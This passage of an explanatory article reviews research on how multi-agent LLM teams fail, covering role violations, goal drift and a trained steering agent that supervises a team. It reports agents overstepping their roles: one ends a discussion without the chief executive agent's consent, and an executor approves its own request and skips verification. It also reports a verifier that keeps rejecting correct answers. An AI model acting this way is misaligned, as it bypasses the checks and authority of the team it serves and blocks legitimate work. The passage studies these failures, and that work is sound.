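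Role violations look much rarer in a broad survey of failures, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six expert annotators helped develop its list of 14 kinds of failure, which a model then used to label 1,642 records of agent teams at work. One kind is disobeying the role specification, where an agent neglects the limits of its role and may behave like another agent. For example, in ChatDev, a simulated software company, an agent ended a discussion without the consent of the agent playing the chief executive.

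In the latest version of the paper, role violations make up 1.5% of the failures. The shares of the 14 kinds of failure add up to 100%, and a team can fail in several ways during one task, so the figure doesn't mean that 1.5% of the teams had a role violation.

Maliha and colleagues' judge found about 33% of messages out of role when only prompts were used. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. A verifier that suggests a sensible next step breaks its contract, but an annotator looking for failures has no reason to record it. Annotators may also record some role violations under other labels. If an executor approves a request itself, for example, an annotator might record that the team skipped verification.

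Still, the low share is a reason not to overstate the importance of role drift. Maliha and colleagues support their concern by citing the survey's broad categories of failed verification and misalignment between agents, not its figure for role violations.

The survey's percentages may not apply to every team, either. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that they come from systems in which agents share an orchestrator (a program that coordinates them) and a workspace. Three of the 14 kinds of failure, including the loss of conversation history, don't arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context. *Maat* (2026) warns that the percentages also differ between revisions of the survey. *Maat* proposes fixed checks whenever one agent hands work to another, including a check of role boundaries, but acknowledges that public evidence for that check is still limited.

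### Goal drift

An agent can also harm its team without leaving its assigned role. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal takes priority over the overall goal. In the paper's example, a verifier repeatedly rejects answers that already satisfy the task, so the searchers have to keep revising them.

| What the verifier does | Role drift | Goal drift |
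|---|---|---|
| Writes a useful plan for the team | Yes | No |
| Keeps rejecting a correct answer | No | Yes |
| Keeps revising the plan after the team has found the answer | Yes | Yes |

Goal drift can also occur in a single agent. In another example, an agent found the actress it needed in its first search, then searched for the same film three more times instead of moving on to the next part of the question.

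A role contract would probably not catch a verifier that rejects correct answers, because rejecting answers is part of its job. Shen and colleagues instead use a steering agent that has access to the overall goal. At each step, it quickly decides whether to intervene, and if so, it reasons at more length and writes an instruction. They trained it by comparing the outcomes of several interventions at the same point in a task with the outcome without intervention.

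In a team with five roles, the trained steering agent raised performance by 5.34 points, while an untrained one lowered it. With a single agent, the gain was 6.66 points after training and 1.84 before, and the trained version intervened less than once per task on average. A developer who adds a supervising model to a team should test whether it helps, because a supervisor that misjudges the work can lower performance, just as a verifier can by rejecting good answers.
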